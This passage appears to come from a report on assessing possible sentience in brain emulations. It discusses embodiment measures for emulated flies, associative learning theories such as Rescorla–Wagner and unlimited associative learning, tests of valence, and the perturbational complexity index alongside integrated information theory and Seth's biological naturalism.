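*Sentient AI in robots and agents* argues that embodiment should not count as decisive evidence of sentience. Reviewers can still learn something from it if they measure how embodied a system is. The systems above differ widely in what passes between network and body.

| System | What reaches the network | How the network affects the body or game |
|---|---|---|
| Eon Systems' fly | taste, antennal touch, vision with little effect | a few neurons select and steer trained controllers |
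| Digital sphinx | 148 body sensors, through random connections | a trained network converts worm motor activity into leg forces |
| Minnick and colleagues' fly | smell and approaching objects | leg motor neurons set the gait, and written rules set the turns |
| Muñoz Arias's walking fly | vision, touch, smell and taste | three types of descending neuron command an engineered controller |
| *Fly Rig Anatomy* | webcam and motion sensors | leg motor neurons set the machine's speed on each side |
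| DishBrain | ball position on eight electrodes, and hit or miss signals | two areas move a paddle up and down |

The first measure is the share of the animal's sensory and motor neurons that the body uses. The totals are the 16,151 sensory neurons and 805 motor neurons in the female connectome that Muñoz Arias ran. The count should include only neurons that affect the body during the run. His walking fly contains all its leg motor neurons, but they would not count because the engineered controller bypasses them.

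The share can mislead if many neurons are combined into one signal. The hobbyist's program reads all 815 of the male fly's motor neurons to light a display, but the walking machine receives only a left speed and a right speed. Reviewers should also ask how many separate signals pass in each direction, and who or what set the rules that convert them.

Delay is easy to measure and matters more for some behaviours than for others. Eon's fly exchanges signals between brain and body every 15 milliseconds, which Eon accepts may be too slow for some behaviours. A walking fly takes about eleven steps a second, so there are about six exchanges per step. A flying fly beats its wings about 200 times a second, so three beats would pass between exchanges. Only simulated time matters with a virtual body, because the program can slow the body to match the brain, but a computer controlling a real body has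 to keep up with real time. On an ordinary processor, the hobbyist's program takes 85 milliseconds to simulate 20 milliseconds, so the room and the machine move about four times too fast for the simulated fly. A graphics processor takes 14 milliseconds, which is fast enough.

These numbers describe the connection but not whether the wiring uses it. To help test that, the team can shuffle the network and see whether the behaviour survives, and replay the recorded commands with the senses switched off. Muñoz Arias warns that small tests are weak. With five shuffled networks, the real one will rank highest or lowest of the six by chance one time in three. Reducing that to one in twenty takes 39 shuffled networks. Even then, his work on the odour experiment shows that shuffling tests only the signal that crosses from network to body, which may be a single number.

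The last measure, whether the body has needs that the brain regulates, bears most directly on the theories of feeling. The fly models score poorly on it. Eon's fly has no hunger. Muñoz Arias precisely tracks the energy that his simulated muscles use, but none of the fly's simulated senses carries this information to the network. DishBrain's living cells need nutrients, but their supply does not depend on how well they play.

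A programmer can add a need in a few lines of code, as with a sleep timer, so reviewers should test whether the modelled brain regulates it. Suppose sugar makes MN9 fire 60 times a second in a simulated fly whose energy store is low and 20 times a second in one whose store is full. If the difference disappears when the team silences the fly's hunger-sensing neurons, the copied circuits regulate the need. If it remains, a line of code is probably adjusting the sugar signal, and reviewers should give the need no more weight than the vacuum cleaner's battery.

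## Reward learning: associative learning as a marker of experience

An emulated fly that eats more when its energy runs low is regulating a need, but it also needs reward learning to find out where food is. Reward learning is a lasting change in behaviour that follows good or bad outcomes. In classical conditioning, an animal learns that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a sound meant food. In instrumental learning, it learns that its own action causes an outcome. Some theorists think an advanced form of this learning shows that an animal has experiences. Simpler forms don't need a brain, and a programmer can write one in a few lines of code.

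### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that an animal learns about a cue only when the outcome surprises it. Each cue has a strength *V*, which measures how strongly it predicts the outcome. After each trial, the strength of every cue that was present changes by

Δ*V* = α (λ − Σ*V*)

Here λ is the size of the outcome, and Σ*V* is the animal's prediction, found by adding up the strengths of all the cues present. The difference between them is the surprise. The learning rate α sets how much of the surprise the animal learns from in one trial. (The original rule splits α into two factors, one for the cue and one for the outcome.)

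Suppose that a tone always comes before a drop of sugar, that λ is 1, and that α is 0.3.

| Trial | Prediction | Surprise | Change in strength | Strength of the tone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.83 |

The animal learns most on the first trial and less on each later one. If the sugar fails to arrive on the sixth trial, the surprise is −0.83, and the strength of the association between the tone and the sugar drops to 0.58.

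Suppose instead that after trial 5 a light comes on with the tone, and sugar still follows. The tone already predicts most of the sugar, so on the first trial with both cues the surprise is only 0.17 and the light gains 0.05. After three such trials the light has a strength of 0.08. In an animal that had never heard the tone, three trials with both cues would give the light a strength of 0.47. Psychologists call this effect blocking. Leon Kamin demonstrated it in rats in the late 1960s, using a noise, a light and an electric shock. Rats that had already learned to fear the noise showed little fear of the light, although it predicted the shock just as well.

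The rule does not cover everything animals learn. If a light comes before the trained tone and no sugar follows, the light gains nothing under the rule, because λ is 0. But many animals do learn to respond to such a light.

### Unlimited associative learning

Israeli scholars Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka have spent two decades developing the idea that one kind of learning shows that an animal is conscious. They borrowed their method from the Hungarian chemist Tibor Gánti, who studied the origin of life. Biologists disagree about what life is, but Gánti listed capacities that most of them accept as jointly sufficient for it, such as metabolism, growth and reproduction. He then looked for one property that requires them all and chose unlimited heredity, the ability to form lineages that vary in an open-ended way.

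Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, apply the method to experience. They list eight hallmarks of consciousness: sharing information widely across the brain, binding features into whole objects, selective attention, representing the world and the body, integrating information over time, a system for evaluating things, agency in a body, and telling self from other. They claim that a living thing with all eight is conscious, but not that any one of them is necessary.

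The property that they think requires all eight is unlimited associative learning, or UAL. An animal with UAL can go on forming new associations in more ways than it could ever exhaust in its lifetime. Birch and colleagues define it by five features:

- **Compound stimuli.** The animal can learn about a pattern of features, such as a black-and-yellow buzzing object with a particular smell.
- **Novel stimuli.** The pattern can be one that the animal has never met and has no inborn reaction to.
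- **Second-order conditioning.** A cue that the animal has already learned about can teach it about a further cue, as the tone does for the light in the last example, so long chains can form.
- **Trace conditioning.** The animal can link a cue to an outcome that arrives after the cue has ended.
- **Revaluation.** The animal quickly changes the value it attaches to a cue or action, for instance when a predator moves in beside a food source.

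They connect each hallmark to this kind of learning. For example, an animal cannot learn about a compound stimulus unless it binds the features together, and it cannot learn what its own actions achieve unless it can tell their effects from other changes in the world.

Birch and colleagues propose testing the link between UAL and consciousness in people, who can say what they experienced. In backward masking, an experimenter flashes a picture and follows it immediately with another, so that the subject reports never seeing the first. If the link holds, the subject may still learn a simple association with the hidden picture, but will fail at trace conditioning, second-order conditioning of compounds and rapid revaluation. Birch and colleagues predict the same for people with blindsight, who report seeing nothing in part of their visual field after brain damage but can still respond to objects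 there. They also predict that whatever brain signals accompany conscious perception will accompany access to UAL.

If the five abilities belong together, brain damage that impairs one should impair the others to some extent, and a species with one should be more likely to have the rest.

### Conditioning across a gap

Much of the human evidence concerns trace conditioning. Clark and Squire (1998), in *Classical Conditioning and Brain Systems*, trained people to blink at a tone that came before a puff of air to the eye. In delay conditioning, the puff began while the tone was still sounding, and both ended together. In trace conditioning, the puff came half a second to a second after the tone ended.

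Amnesic patients with damage to the hippocampus and nearby areas learned delay conditioning at a normal rate but failed at trace conditioning, in which a gap separates the tone from the puff. Healthy volunteers learned delay conditioning whether or not they noticed that the tone predicted the puff, but only those who noticed learned trace conditioning. *Unlimited Associative Learning and the Theory-Light Approach to Non-human Consciousness* (Gottlieb, 2024) reports that a later study asked some volunteers to predict the puff and others to predict their own blinks. Trace conditioning worked only in the group predicting the puff, presumably because the other task drew attention away from the tone.

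In these experiments, awareness means knowing that one event predicts another. The volunteers who missed the connection still heard the tone and felt the puff, and the amnesic patients were awake throughout. Failure at trace conditioning is therefore no sign that a system lacks experiences, and a review triggered only by success would have excluded these patients.

UAL can serve as a marker only if success at it implies experience, and several findings cast doubt on this. *Awareness is necessary for differential trace and delay eyeblink conditioning in humans* followed Clark and Squire's procedure and found learning only in volunteers who were aware of the connection between the stimuli, with or without a gap between them. If that is right, trace conditioning has no special link to awareness in people.

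*What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, a review of evidence on pain in fish, collects cases in which trace conditioning succeeded without apparent awareness. People have learned across a gap between cue and outcome while asleep, and with cues flashed too briefly to see. Guinea pigs have done so after surgeons removed the upper parts of their brains. Monkeys with damage to the visual cortex learned that a cue in the blind part of their visual field predicted juice. If these results hold up, the predictions about masking and blindsight fail for trace conditioning. Defenders of UAL could reply that none of these subjects had to learn about a novel compound across the gap. According to the review, learning how long a gap lasts may also still require awareness.

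Evidence from patients is mixed too. Sangare, Munoz-Musat and colleagues (2024), in *Pain anticipation is a new behavioural sign of minimally conscious state*, touched a patient's finger for two seconds, waited about a second, and then pressed hard on the nail. They repeated this up to three times and checked whether the patient withdrew the hand at the touch alone.

| Diagnosis | Patients who anticipated the pain |
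|---|---|
| Vegetative state | 0 of 24 |
| Minimally conscious, without signs of language | 7 of 17 |
| Minimally conscious, with signs of language | 10 of 11 |
| Emerged from the minimally conscious state | 5 of 5 |

The separation is striking, but the staff had warned patients that they would test responses to unpleasant stimuli, so a patient who understood the warning might have pulled away without learning anything from the trials. Sangare and colleagues say that the response reflects a cortex-dependent state, but not necessarily conscious processing. It did not predict who would recover consciousness. *Fishnition* cites successful trace conditioning in vegetative patients as a reason to doubt the link between trace conditioning and consciousness.

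### Learning in spinal cords and sea slugs

Simpler learning is possible even after the loss of almost the whole brain. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* describes rats whose spinal cords had been surgically disconnected from their brains. The rats learned to hold up a hind leg to avoid shocks to the foot, and those that had learned with one leg learned faster with the other. A spinal cord is not sentient under any position in Birch's range, so a rule requiring review of anything that learns from punishment would be falsely triggered here.

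Cats without a midbrain or forebrain learned that one tone predicted a shock and another did not. When the experimenters swapped the tones, the cats learned the new arrangement too. Without a midbrain, they would not be sentient on any of Birch's five positions. This counts against treating reversal learning as a marker of experience, although the cats learned slowly and unlimited associative learning (UAL) requires rapid change.

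The isolated spinal cord seems unable to learn arbitrary new actions. In each case above, training changed the form or timing of a reaction the animal already had. Rats without the upper brain failed to learn to climb onto a platform to escape a tank of water, but rats that had lost only the cortex succeeded. This result only partly supports the midbrain theories, because the rats that failed lacked the thalamus and other structures as well as the cortex, and some may have kept much of the midbrain.

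The sea slug *Aplysia* has a small nervous system and no complex brain. It withdraws its gill when something touches its siphon, a spout on its back. If a shock to the tail repeatedly follows a light touch, the slug comes to withdraw its gill more strongly in response to the touch alone. Ginsburg and Jablonka think that slugs and nematode worms learn too little to have unlimited associative learning (UAL). Birch and colleagues call this very tentative, and note that a pond snail has managed second-order conditioning with simple tastes. They intend UAL only as a marker for identifying conscious animals, so its absence would not show that the slug lacks consciousness. In their reply to nine commentaries on the proposal, they declined to add a marker for the absence of consciousness.

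### Bees, flies and the disputed consensus

Honeybees and fruit flies can learn about novel visual compounds, and both can do second-order conditioning with smells. Evidence for trace conditioning was weaker when Birch and colleagues wrote, because a smell may linger until the sugar or shock arrives. Gottlieb cites later work in which fruit flies linked a visual cue to an outcome up to 20 seconds after it, and the experimenters could be more confident that a visual cue had gone.

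As far as Birch and colleagues knew, nobody had tested all the abilities that make up UAL together in any animal, even a rat. Insects might handle sights and smells through separate mechanisms, neither of which is UAL. *Animal sentience* treats trace conditioning in honeybees as weak evidence of sentience on its own, but stronger if bees also show other abilities that conscious perception aids in people, such as rapid reversal learning.

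Gottlieb doubts that UAL has the broad support claimed for it. He argues that if trace conditioning matters, it is because it requires information to reach many brain systems at once. On global workspace theory, a fly that learns to link two stimuli separated by a time gap would therefore probably have experiences. On recurrent processing theory, consciousness depends on feedback within sensory areas, which is separate from wide access to information. On higher-order theories, a creature must represent its own mental states to be conscious, and Gottlieb finds no evidence that insects do. Birch and colleagues accept that their proposal is incompatible with higher-order thought theories, and reject those theories.

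This objection weakens UAL as a neutral marker, but it matters less for a precautionary review, which needs support from only one serious position. Birch places Ginsburg and Jablonka's theory within R5, so a review board could give weight to successful tests in bees without claiming that they would convince most theorists.

### How a fly's brain learns about smells

The mushroom body is the main centre for learning about smells in the insect brain. A fruit fly has one on each side, each with about 2,000 neurons called Kenyon cells. Any one smell activates only a small share of them. The Kenyon cells connect to a few dozen output neurons, some of which promote approaching a smell and others avoiding it.

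Dopamine-releasing neurons also reach the mushroom body. Some respond to rewards such as sugar, and others to punishments such as shock. If dopamine arrives at about the same time as a smell, it usually weakens the connections from the Kenyon cells that the smell activates to nearby output neurons. Many reward-signalling dopamine neurons act on outputs that favour avoidance, so pairing a smell with sugar makes the smell attractive by weakening the fly's tendency to avoid it.

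In an invented example, a smell activates 100 Kenyon cells, and each sends one unit of excitation to an approach neuron and one to an avoidance neuron, so both neurons get 100 units. Sugar then weakens the active cells' connections to the avoidance neuron by 40 percent. The next time the smell appears, the approach neuron gets 100 units and the avoidance neuron gets 60, so the fly moves towards the smell. A second smell also activates 100 Kenyon cells, but shares only 10 of them with the first. The approach neuron then gets 100 units and the avoidance neuron gets 96, so the fly's response to the second smell hardly changes.

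A connectome gives a modeller the wiring for this process but not the rule by which the connections change. The modeller has to supply that rule, and a common form is

Δ*w* = −η × *K* × *D*

where *w* is the strength of a connection, *K* is the recent activity of its Kenyon cell, *D* is the dopamine reaching it, and η is a learning rate. If *K* fades slowly after the smell has gone, the model can learn across a gap. With a *K* that halves every 10 seconds, a quarter of the signal remains after 20 seconds, the longest gap in the fly experiments that Gottlieb cites. The model then passes a simple trace-conditioning test with one fading number per Kenyon cell, and nothing resembling a global workspace.

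Second-order conditioning needs only one more connection. If the avoidance neuron inhibits the sugar-signalling dopamine neurons, a smell that the model has learned to associate with sugar excites the avoidance neuron less, so the dopamine neurons fire more even if no sugar arrives. A new smell presented just before the learned one can then also become attractive. In 2021 Linnie Jiang and Ashok Litwin-Kumar published a network model that followed the known layout of the mushroom body and learned such tasks. They did not prescribe what each dopamine neuron should signal, but the neurons as a group came to signal something like the surprise in the Rescorla–Wagner rule.

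### Plasticity as a review gate

Eon's virtual fly, like most fly models, largely lacks this kind of learning. The company expects that reproducing more of the fly's behaviour will require additional learning, but this could mean more training by engineers rather than a fly that learns from its own experience.

The gate should apply only when the brain model's own connections change as it runs. It should not apply when engineers adjust a model between runs until it walks well and then fix every connection, or when they attach a separate controller that learns while the brain model stays the same, as in the digital sphinx. Developers have to write the rule that changes the connections and turn it on, so they know when the gate applies. An inspector can look for that rule in the code and compare the connections saved before and after a run.

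Turning on plasticity is a clear moment for review, but an earlier review may be needed. Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, stress that UAL marks a transition in evolution, not a stage in an individual's development. Babies cannot yet show much UAL, which requires a store of memories, but Jablonka and Ginsburg consider them conscious because they are born with an active brain whose organisation evolved to support it. If software can be sentient, the same reasoning could apply to a copied adult mouse brain with its plasticity switched off.

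The theory of unlimited associative learning (UAL) does not directly settle whether learning in software indicates consciousness. Birch and colleagues consider the objection that an artificial system might have open-ended learning without the hallmarks of consciousness. They reply that such a system would owe its ability to human designers, as a computer virus owes its ability to copy itself to a programmer. On their view, UAL marks consciousness in living things that evolved it, so a designed system that has it is not a counterexample. An emulation doesn't fit neatly into either category, because people build it but copy mechanisms that evolved. A reviewer would do better to check whether those mechanisms are present than to infer them from the emulation's test scores.

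A second review would still be worthwhile when plasticity is turned on, because experiments can then have lasting effects on the model. In a model with fixed connections, a simulated shock has no effect after activity settles. With plasticity, the shock might produce a fear that carries over into every later test, unless the team restores an earlier copy.

Developing a learning rule also takes many simulated shocks. A standard training session for living flies gives about a dozen shocks in a minute. If a team tests 1,000 combinations of settings with one session each, it delivers about 12,000 simulated shocks before it has an emulation that learns correctly. Before it uses shocks on the whole brain, the team should explain why it cannot choose the settings using sugar rewards instead, or by simulating only the mushroom body.

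### Reward signals and felt reward

According to *What the functions of consciousness are*, the psychologist Edward Thorndike's law of effect held that conscious feelings of pleasure and pain stamp in learned behaviour. The Rescorla–Wagner rule doesn't require these feelings, only a number for the outcome. Programs that learn from rewards can master board games, and few people think the programs feel pleasure when they win.

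Nor does the sign of the number show whether the program is having a good time. Imagine a program that chooses between two levers, one worth 1 and the other 0. Now subtract 1 from both rewards and from the program's starting predictions. One lever is worth 0 and the other −1, but every surprise is the same size as before. A program that chooses by comparing its predictions will make the same choices. Someone reading the rewards as feelings would conclude that the first program enjoys its successes and the second never has a pleasant moment. (The equivalence can fail if the program can end the game early.)

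Dopamine in the fly is similarly ambiguous. In the mushroom body it helps the fly learn about both sugar and shock, so a board that measured only the total dopamine in an emulation could not tell reward from punishment. The board would also have to know which neurons had released the dopamine and where.

People can also work for a reward that they say they do not feel. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* describes former opioid addicts who pressed a lever for morphine doses too small, by their own report, to notice. In other experiments, volunteers gripped a handle harder when a picture of a larger sum of money flashed up too briefly to see. These experiments show that a reward can influence how hard someone works without producing a pleasure they can report. They do not show that unfelt rewards can teach a new action, because the participants already knew the task.

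### A test for valence

A reward signal can exist without valence (felt pleasure or pain), so reviewers need a test that goes beyond improvement with practice. One candidate is outcome devaluation, which Birch and colleagues cite as evidence of flexible values. An animal learns to press a lever for sugar. The experimenters then feed it sugar until it wants no more and give it the lever again, but pressing it no longer delivers sugar.

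An animal that relied only on a stored strength, like the 0.83 in the earlier example, would press as before until new trials lowered that strength. An animal that knows the lever brings sugar, and that sugar is no longer worth having, presses less at once. Jablonka and Ginsburg follow the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, who think that such goal-directed behaviour implies consciousness. But a program could pass this test with two stored facts, that the lever gives sugar and that sugar is currently worth nothing, so passing shows more than habit but not necessarily feeling.

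A broader test would check whether a single evaluation affects many kinds of behaviour. An injured animal may eat less, explore less, protect the wound and give up food to reach a safer place. If a separate reflex produced each of these changes, the changes could vary independently. But if the animal weighs all its options against one evaluation of how badly things are going, altering that evaluation should alter all these behaviours together.

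An emulation allows experimenters to test this more precisely than they could in a living animal. They would first look for neurons that respond to several different kinds of harm, such as heat, a bitter taste and injury. They would then silence those neurons in a copy of the model and check whether the trade-offs change while simple withdrawal reflexes remain. On the midbrain theories, the search in a mouse would start in the midbrain, and on R5 the central complex is a reasonable place to look in a fly. The result would be more convincing if the copied wiring produced the effect before anyone tuned the model to pass the test.

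Even a positive result would leave theorists divided. Someone who accepts R4 or R5 has reason to think an evaluation of this kind, in the right circuits, is close to what feeling consists of. Someone who holds a higher-order theory would also want evidence that the model represents its own state. Someone who doubts that software can have experiences would say the team had found only a variable that strongly influences the rest of the model.

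Testing for valence could cause suffering if the model can suffer, so the order of the experiments matters. A team can study trade-offs by offering sugar of different strengths at different distances, and devaluation by letting the simulated animal eat its fill. It would need to justify each test that uses heat, injury or shock separately.

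## Response to perturbation: a consciousness test for patients

Tests of learning and valence need a subject that can act. Some patients with brain injuries cannot, and neither can an emulation without a body. Neuroscientists in Milan, Liège and Wisconsin developed a test for such patients that requires no behaviour. They send a magnetic pulse into the cortex and measure how complex the brain's response is, which gives a score called the perturbational complexity index (PCI). Of all the candidate landmarks, PCI has the most direct support from people who could say afterwards whether they had been conscious.

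### From a pulse to a number

Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, start from two features of experience. An experience has many specific details (differentiation) and forms a single whole (integration). If the cortex produces experience, a pulse to a conscious cortex should activate many areas in different ways. In the team's earlier experiments, the response of an unconscious brain either stayed near the site of the pulse or spread widely in one uniform wave.

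They calculate the index in four steps:

1. A coil over the scalp delivers a magnetic pulse, which makes the neurons beneath it fire, while 60 electrodes record the EEG. The experimenters repeat this about 150 times and average the recordings, so that activity unrelated to the pulse cancels out.
2. A computer program estimates which points on the cortex produced the signal. A statistical test then marks each point as active (1) or inactive (0) at each moment of the first 300 milliseconds. The result is a grid with a row for each point and a column for each moment.
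3. A compression algorithm, published by Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv in 1976, counts the different patterns needed to describe the grid.
4. The experimenters divide this count by the number of patterns that a random grid would need if it had the same size and the same share of ones.

If *c* is the number of patterns, *L* the number of entries in the grid and *p* the share of ones, then

PCI = *c* × log<sub>2</sub>*L* / (*L* × *H*), where *H* = −*p* log<sub>2</sub>*p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*)

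*H* is the entropy of the grid. It is 1 when half the entries are ones and smaller when ones are rarer or more common.

Here are two invented responses in four brain areas over eight moments.

| Area | Uniform response | Varied response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11110000 | 11010010 |
| 2 | 11110000 | 01110001 |
| 3 | 11110000 | 00101110 |
| 4 | 11110000 | 10000111 |

The algorithm reads each grid row by row as one string of 32 digits. It ends a pattern at the first digit that makes the current stretch impossible to copy from earlier in the string. The uniform response splits into four patterns: 1, 1110, 0001 and a long remainder that repeats what came before. The varied response splits into eight: 1, 10, 100, 10011, 1000, 100101, 1101000 and 0111. Half the entries in each grid are ones, so *H* is 1, and log<sub>2</sub>32 is 5. The uniform response scores 4 × 5 / 32, or 0.63, and the varied one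 scores 1.25.

A score above 1 is possible because the formula gives random grids a score of 1 only when they are very large. A more realistic grid might have, for example, 1,000 points and 100 moments, with ones in a fifth of its entries. A random grid of that kind needs about 4,350 patterns. A response that needs 2,200 scores 0.51, and one that needs 1,000 scores 0.23.

### Sleepers, anaesthetised volunteers and patients

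Casali and colleagues calculated the index for 52 people.

| Group | People | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy and awake | 32 | 0.44 to 0.67 |
| Same volunteers in deep sleep or under anaesthesia | 24 | 0.12 to 0.31 |
| Same volunteers under light sedation | 6 | 0.34 to 0.42 |
| Vegetative state | 6 | 0.19 to 0.31 |
| Minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.32 to 0.49 |
| Emerged from the minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37 to 0.52 |
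| Locked-in syndrome | 2 | 0.51 to 0.62 |

The locked-in patients were fully aware but could communicate reliably only through vertical eye movements. The volunteers received three anaesthetics that act on the brain in different ways, and the scores fell into the same low range with each.

In one sleeping volunteer, a stronger pulse did not produce a higher score. A weak pulse caused a brief local response and a stronger one set off a slow wave across much of the cortex, but both responses scored below 0.25, compared with 0.51 when the volunteer was awake. Another volunteer scored 0.46 during rapid eye movement sleep and described a dream on waking. The index therefore seems to track experience rather than responsiveness, though a single dreamer is weak evidence.

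Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, set a cut-off by testing 150 people who could report whether they had been conscious, some healthy and others with brain injuries. A cut-off of 0.31 separated the conscious from the unconscious without error, even when the conscious people were dreaming or under ketamine, an anaesthetic that can leave people in a dreamlike state. When the team applied the cut-off to patients who could not communicate, 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients (94.7 percent) and 9 of 43 vegetative patients scored in the conscious range.

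The perfect result should be discounted somewhat, because Casarotto and colleagues chose the cut-off using the same 150 people. In *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020) applied the same cut-off to 24 new patients in Moscow, and the analysts did not know the diagnoses. Eleven of the 12 minimally conscious patients scored above the cut-off of 0.31, as did 4 of the 11 who showed only reflexes. Six months later, the team could trace three of those four. One had become minimally conscious and two had not improved.

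Nobody knows whether those two were conscious when tested. Their high scores may reflect hidden awareness, or the index may sometimes be wrong. The validation also relies on volunteers' memory, so someone who had an experience under anaesthesia and forgot it would count as unconscious.

A midbrain theorist could also object that the test cannot be used on someone born without most of their cortex, because the pulse goes into the cortex and the grid describes only the cortex. On the positions Birch calls R4 and R5, that person might still feel pain.

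### Rats, slices and organoids

*General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation* describes the same test in rats, with electrodes in the brain instead of a coil. Scores were lower under propofol anaesthesia than during wakefulness at every pulse strength. The study links the drop to brief silences in neural activity, like those in deep sleep, that interrupt signalling between cortical areas. *Cortico-thalamo-cortical interactions modulate electrically evoked EEG responses in mice* (Claar, Rembado and colleagues, 2023) connects the shape of the response to signals passing between cortex and thalamus. A model of the cortex alone, like the one on Fugaku, might therefore respond differently from a cortex in an animal.

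Researchers have also adapted the index for slices of cortex. In *Impact of GABAA and GABAB Inhibition on Cortical Dynamics and Perturbational Complexity*, an electrode gives the slice a 0.1-millisecond pulse about every ten seconds, and other electrodes record spikes from groups of neurons. In this setting the index describes the state of a network. Almost nobody thinks a slice is conscious, so a high score would be a false trigger for ethical review.

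*‘Consciousnessoids’* proposes using the index on brain organoids, because recordings of their spontaneous activity cannot settle whether they have experiences. *Spontaneous and Perturbational Complexity in Cortical Cultures* gives one reason to prefer measuring the response to a pulse. Many measures of spontaneous activity capture how varied the activity is but not how much the parts of the network influence one another. Two unconnected clumps of noisy neurons can look complex on such measures even though a pulse to one will never reach the other.

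Even so, a score for an organoid would be hard to interpret, because no organoid can report an experience to check it against.

### Running the test on an emulation

An emulation is an almost ideal subject for this test. An experimenter can stimulate any neuron, including those deep in the midbrain that a magnetic coil cannot reach, and record every neuron in the model. No skull blurs the signal, so the experimenter doesn't have to estimate where the activity came from. Restoring a saved copy afterwards undoes any lasting effect of the pulses.

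The test is also quick. Twenty pulses, with 300 milliseconds of recording before and after each, take 12 seconds of simulated time. At the speed of the Fugaku simulation, this would take less than seven minutes to compute.

Modellers should average an emulation's response to a pulse over many trials, with fresh noise in each run, as is done with people. Averaging keeps only the part of the response that recurs each time. *A comprehensive neural simulation of slow-wave sleep and highly responsive wakefulness dynamics* follows this approach, with the same pulse in sets of 20 trials. An experimenter could instead run the emulation twice with identical random noise, once with a pulse and once without, and attribute every difference to the pulse. But in many networks that fire irregularly, one extra spike can change the timing of nearly all later spikes. The grid of differences would then look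 random and score close to 1, even though the network's response was not organised.

So far, modellers have mainly computed the index in whole-brain models that describe each region by its average activity. *A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity* compares four simulated states, with 60 runs of each. One important setting is how much harder each spike makes it for an excitatory neuron to fire again.

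| Simulated state | Tiring after each spike (picoamperes) | Other change from waking |
|---|---|---|
| Awake | 5 | none |
| Anaesthesia that blocks NMDA receptors, which carry excitation | 30 | excitatory currents fade faster |
| Anaesthesia that strengthens GABA | 30 | inhibitory currents last longer |
| Deep sleep | 120 | none |

The index was highest in the waking model and lower in the other three, as it is in people. The match is less convincing for ketamine, which blocks NMDA receptors but leaves people's scores in the conscious range. The modellers chose the settings to represent unconsciousness, so the low scores show how those settings affect the network. They cannot show that the model lost consciousness, because nobody has reason to think the waking model was conscious.

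A gate that opened for every high score would require a full review of a few dozen linked equations in their waking setting.

A low score is an even worse reason to skip a review, because it describes a brain only at the time of the pulse. Doctors want to know that about a patient, but a review board needs to know whether an emulation could have experiences at any time during the project. A healthy person in deep sleep scores below 0.31 and later wakes up. An emulated mouse could score low because its modeller had set it to sleep, and changing one setting might wake it.

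### Why 0.31 is a human number

The cut-off is specific to the method as well as the species. In the invented example, the four-area response was completely uniform, yet it scored 0.63, twice the human cut-off, because the grid was so small. A model with a few dozen regions has the same problem to a lesser degree.

Studies apply the same formula to very different data. In people, the grid records estimated electrical currents over 300 milliseconds. *Emergent complexity and rhythms in evoked and spontaneous dynamics* (2025) uses the simulated voltage of each brain region. *Strength-dependent perturbation of whole-brain model working in different regimes* uses simulated brain scans taken every 0.72 seconds. It measures the 200 scans (144 seconds) after the stimulus ends and counts a region as active when its signal is more than two standard deviations above its mean. Changing any of these choices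 can change the same model's score.

The clinical test has more than one version. According to *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, the original method needs at least 60 electrodes and a model of the signal's sources, and a faster variant has a sensitivity of 91.9 percent. *State-dependent brain responsiveness, from local circuits to the whole brain* (2025) explains that this type of variant works on sparse recordings from inside the skull and needs no source model. Its scores are on a different scale, so the 0.31 cutoff does not apply to them.

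A team emulating a mouse could calibrate the test against living mice. It would give awake and anaesthetised animals the same pulse, record from a fixed set of sites, and take simulated recordings from matching sites in the emulation. If the emulation scored like an awake mouse, that would be evidence that signals spread through it much as they do in the animal, which is useful for judging its fidelity. Whether such an emulation feels anything also depends on what kind of physical system can be conscious.

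### Integrated information theory and the chip

*‘Consciousnessoids’* traces the index to integrated information theory (IIT), whose founder, Giulio Tononi, co-wrote the 2013 study. According to IIT, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts together have causal effects on one another that they lack separately.

If two switches each copy the other's last position, cutting the connection between them changes how both behave. If each switch copies only its own last position, the cut makes no difference, because the pair was never one system. IIT defines a quantity, Φ (phi), that roughly measures how much of a system's causal structure would disappear if the system were divided at its weakest point. A brain whose areas constantly affect one another should have a high Φ.

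Φ depends on a system's physical parts and their connections. A neuron in an emulated mouse may influence thousands of others, but each transistor in the processor running the emulation depends directly on only a few others. The processor fetches the numbers that represent a neuron, updates them and stores them. Its circuits are the same whether it is running the emulation or any other program. Defenders of IIT conclude that an ordinary computer running a perfect emulation would have almost no experience, and none that resembled the mouse's.

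A perfect emulation of an awake person would respond to a pulse as the person does and get the same score on the index, but according to IIT it would still not be conscious. *A Compression-Complexity Measure of Integrated Information* (2016) describes a gap between the index and the theory and proposes a measure to bridge it. The gap matters less in living brains, because the neurons that produce the response are also the physical parts the theory is about.

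Birch separates a modest version of IIT from the full theory. The modest version holds that conscious experience in humans depends on a highly integrated region at the back of the cortex. The full theory holds that any causally integrated system, including a kidney organoid, has some form of consciousness. Birch finds no empirical evidence for the full theory and does not count it among the realistic positions. By the same standard, a board should not exempt emulations from review based on the full theory alone. IIT also does not yet explain what makes an experience good or bad, so even a high Φ would leave open whether a system was sentient in Birch's sense.

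### Seth's argument from life

*Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, by Anil Seth, gives a different argument against conscious software. Seth argues against computational functionalism, the view that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness. He accepts that a computer can simulate any mechanism, at least approximately, but notes that a simulation usually lacks the powers of the thing simulated, just as a computer that forecasts a storm does not get wet. A simulated brain would be certain to have experiences only if computation were enough for experience, which Seth disputes.

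Seth then argues that brains don't divide well into software and hardware. He cites work suggesting that some spikes protect the neuron that fires them from a build-up of damaging chemicals, so signalling also helps keep the cell alive. Nitric oxide, a gas that carries signals in the brain, passes through cell membranes instead of travelling along connections. A connectome records neither the protective role of spikes nor the spread of nitric oxide.

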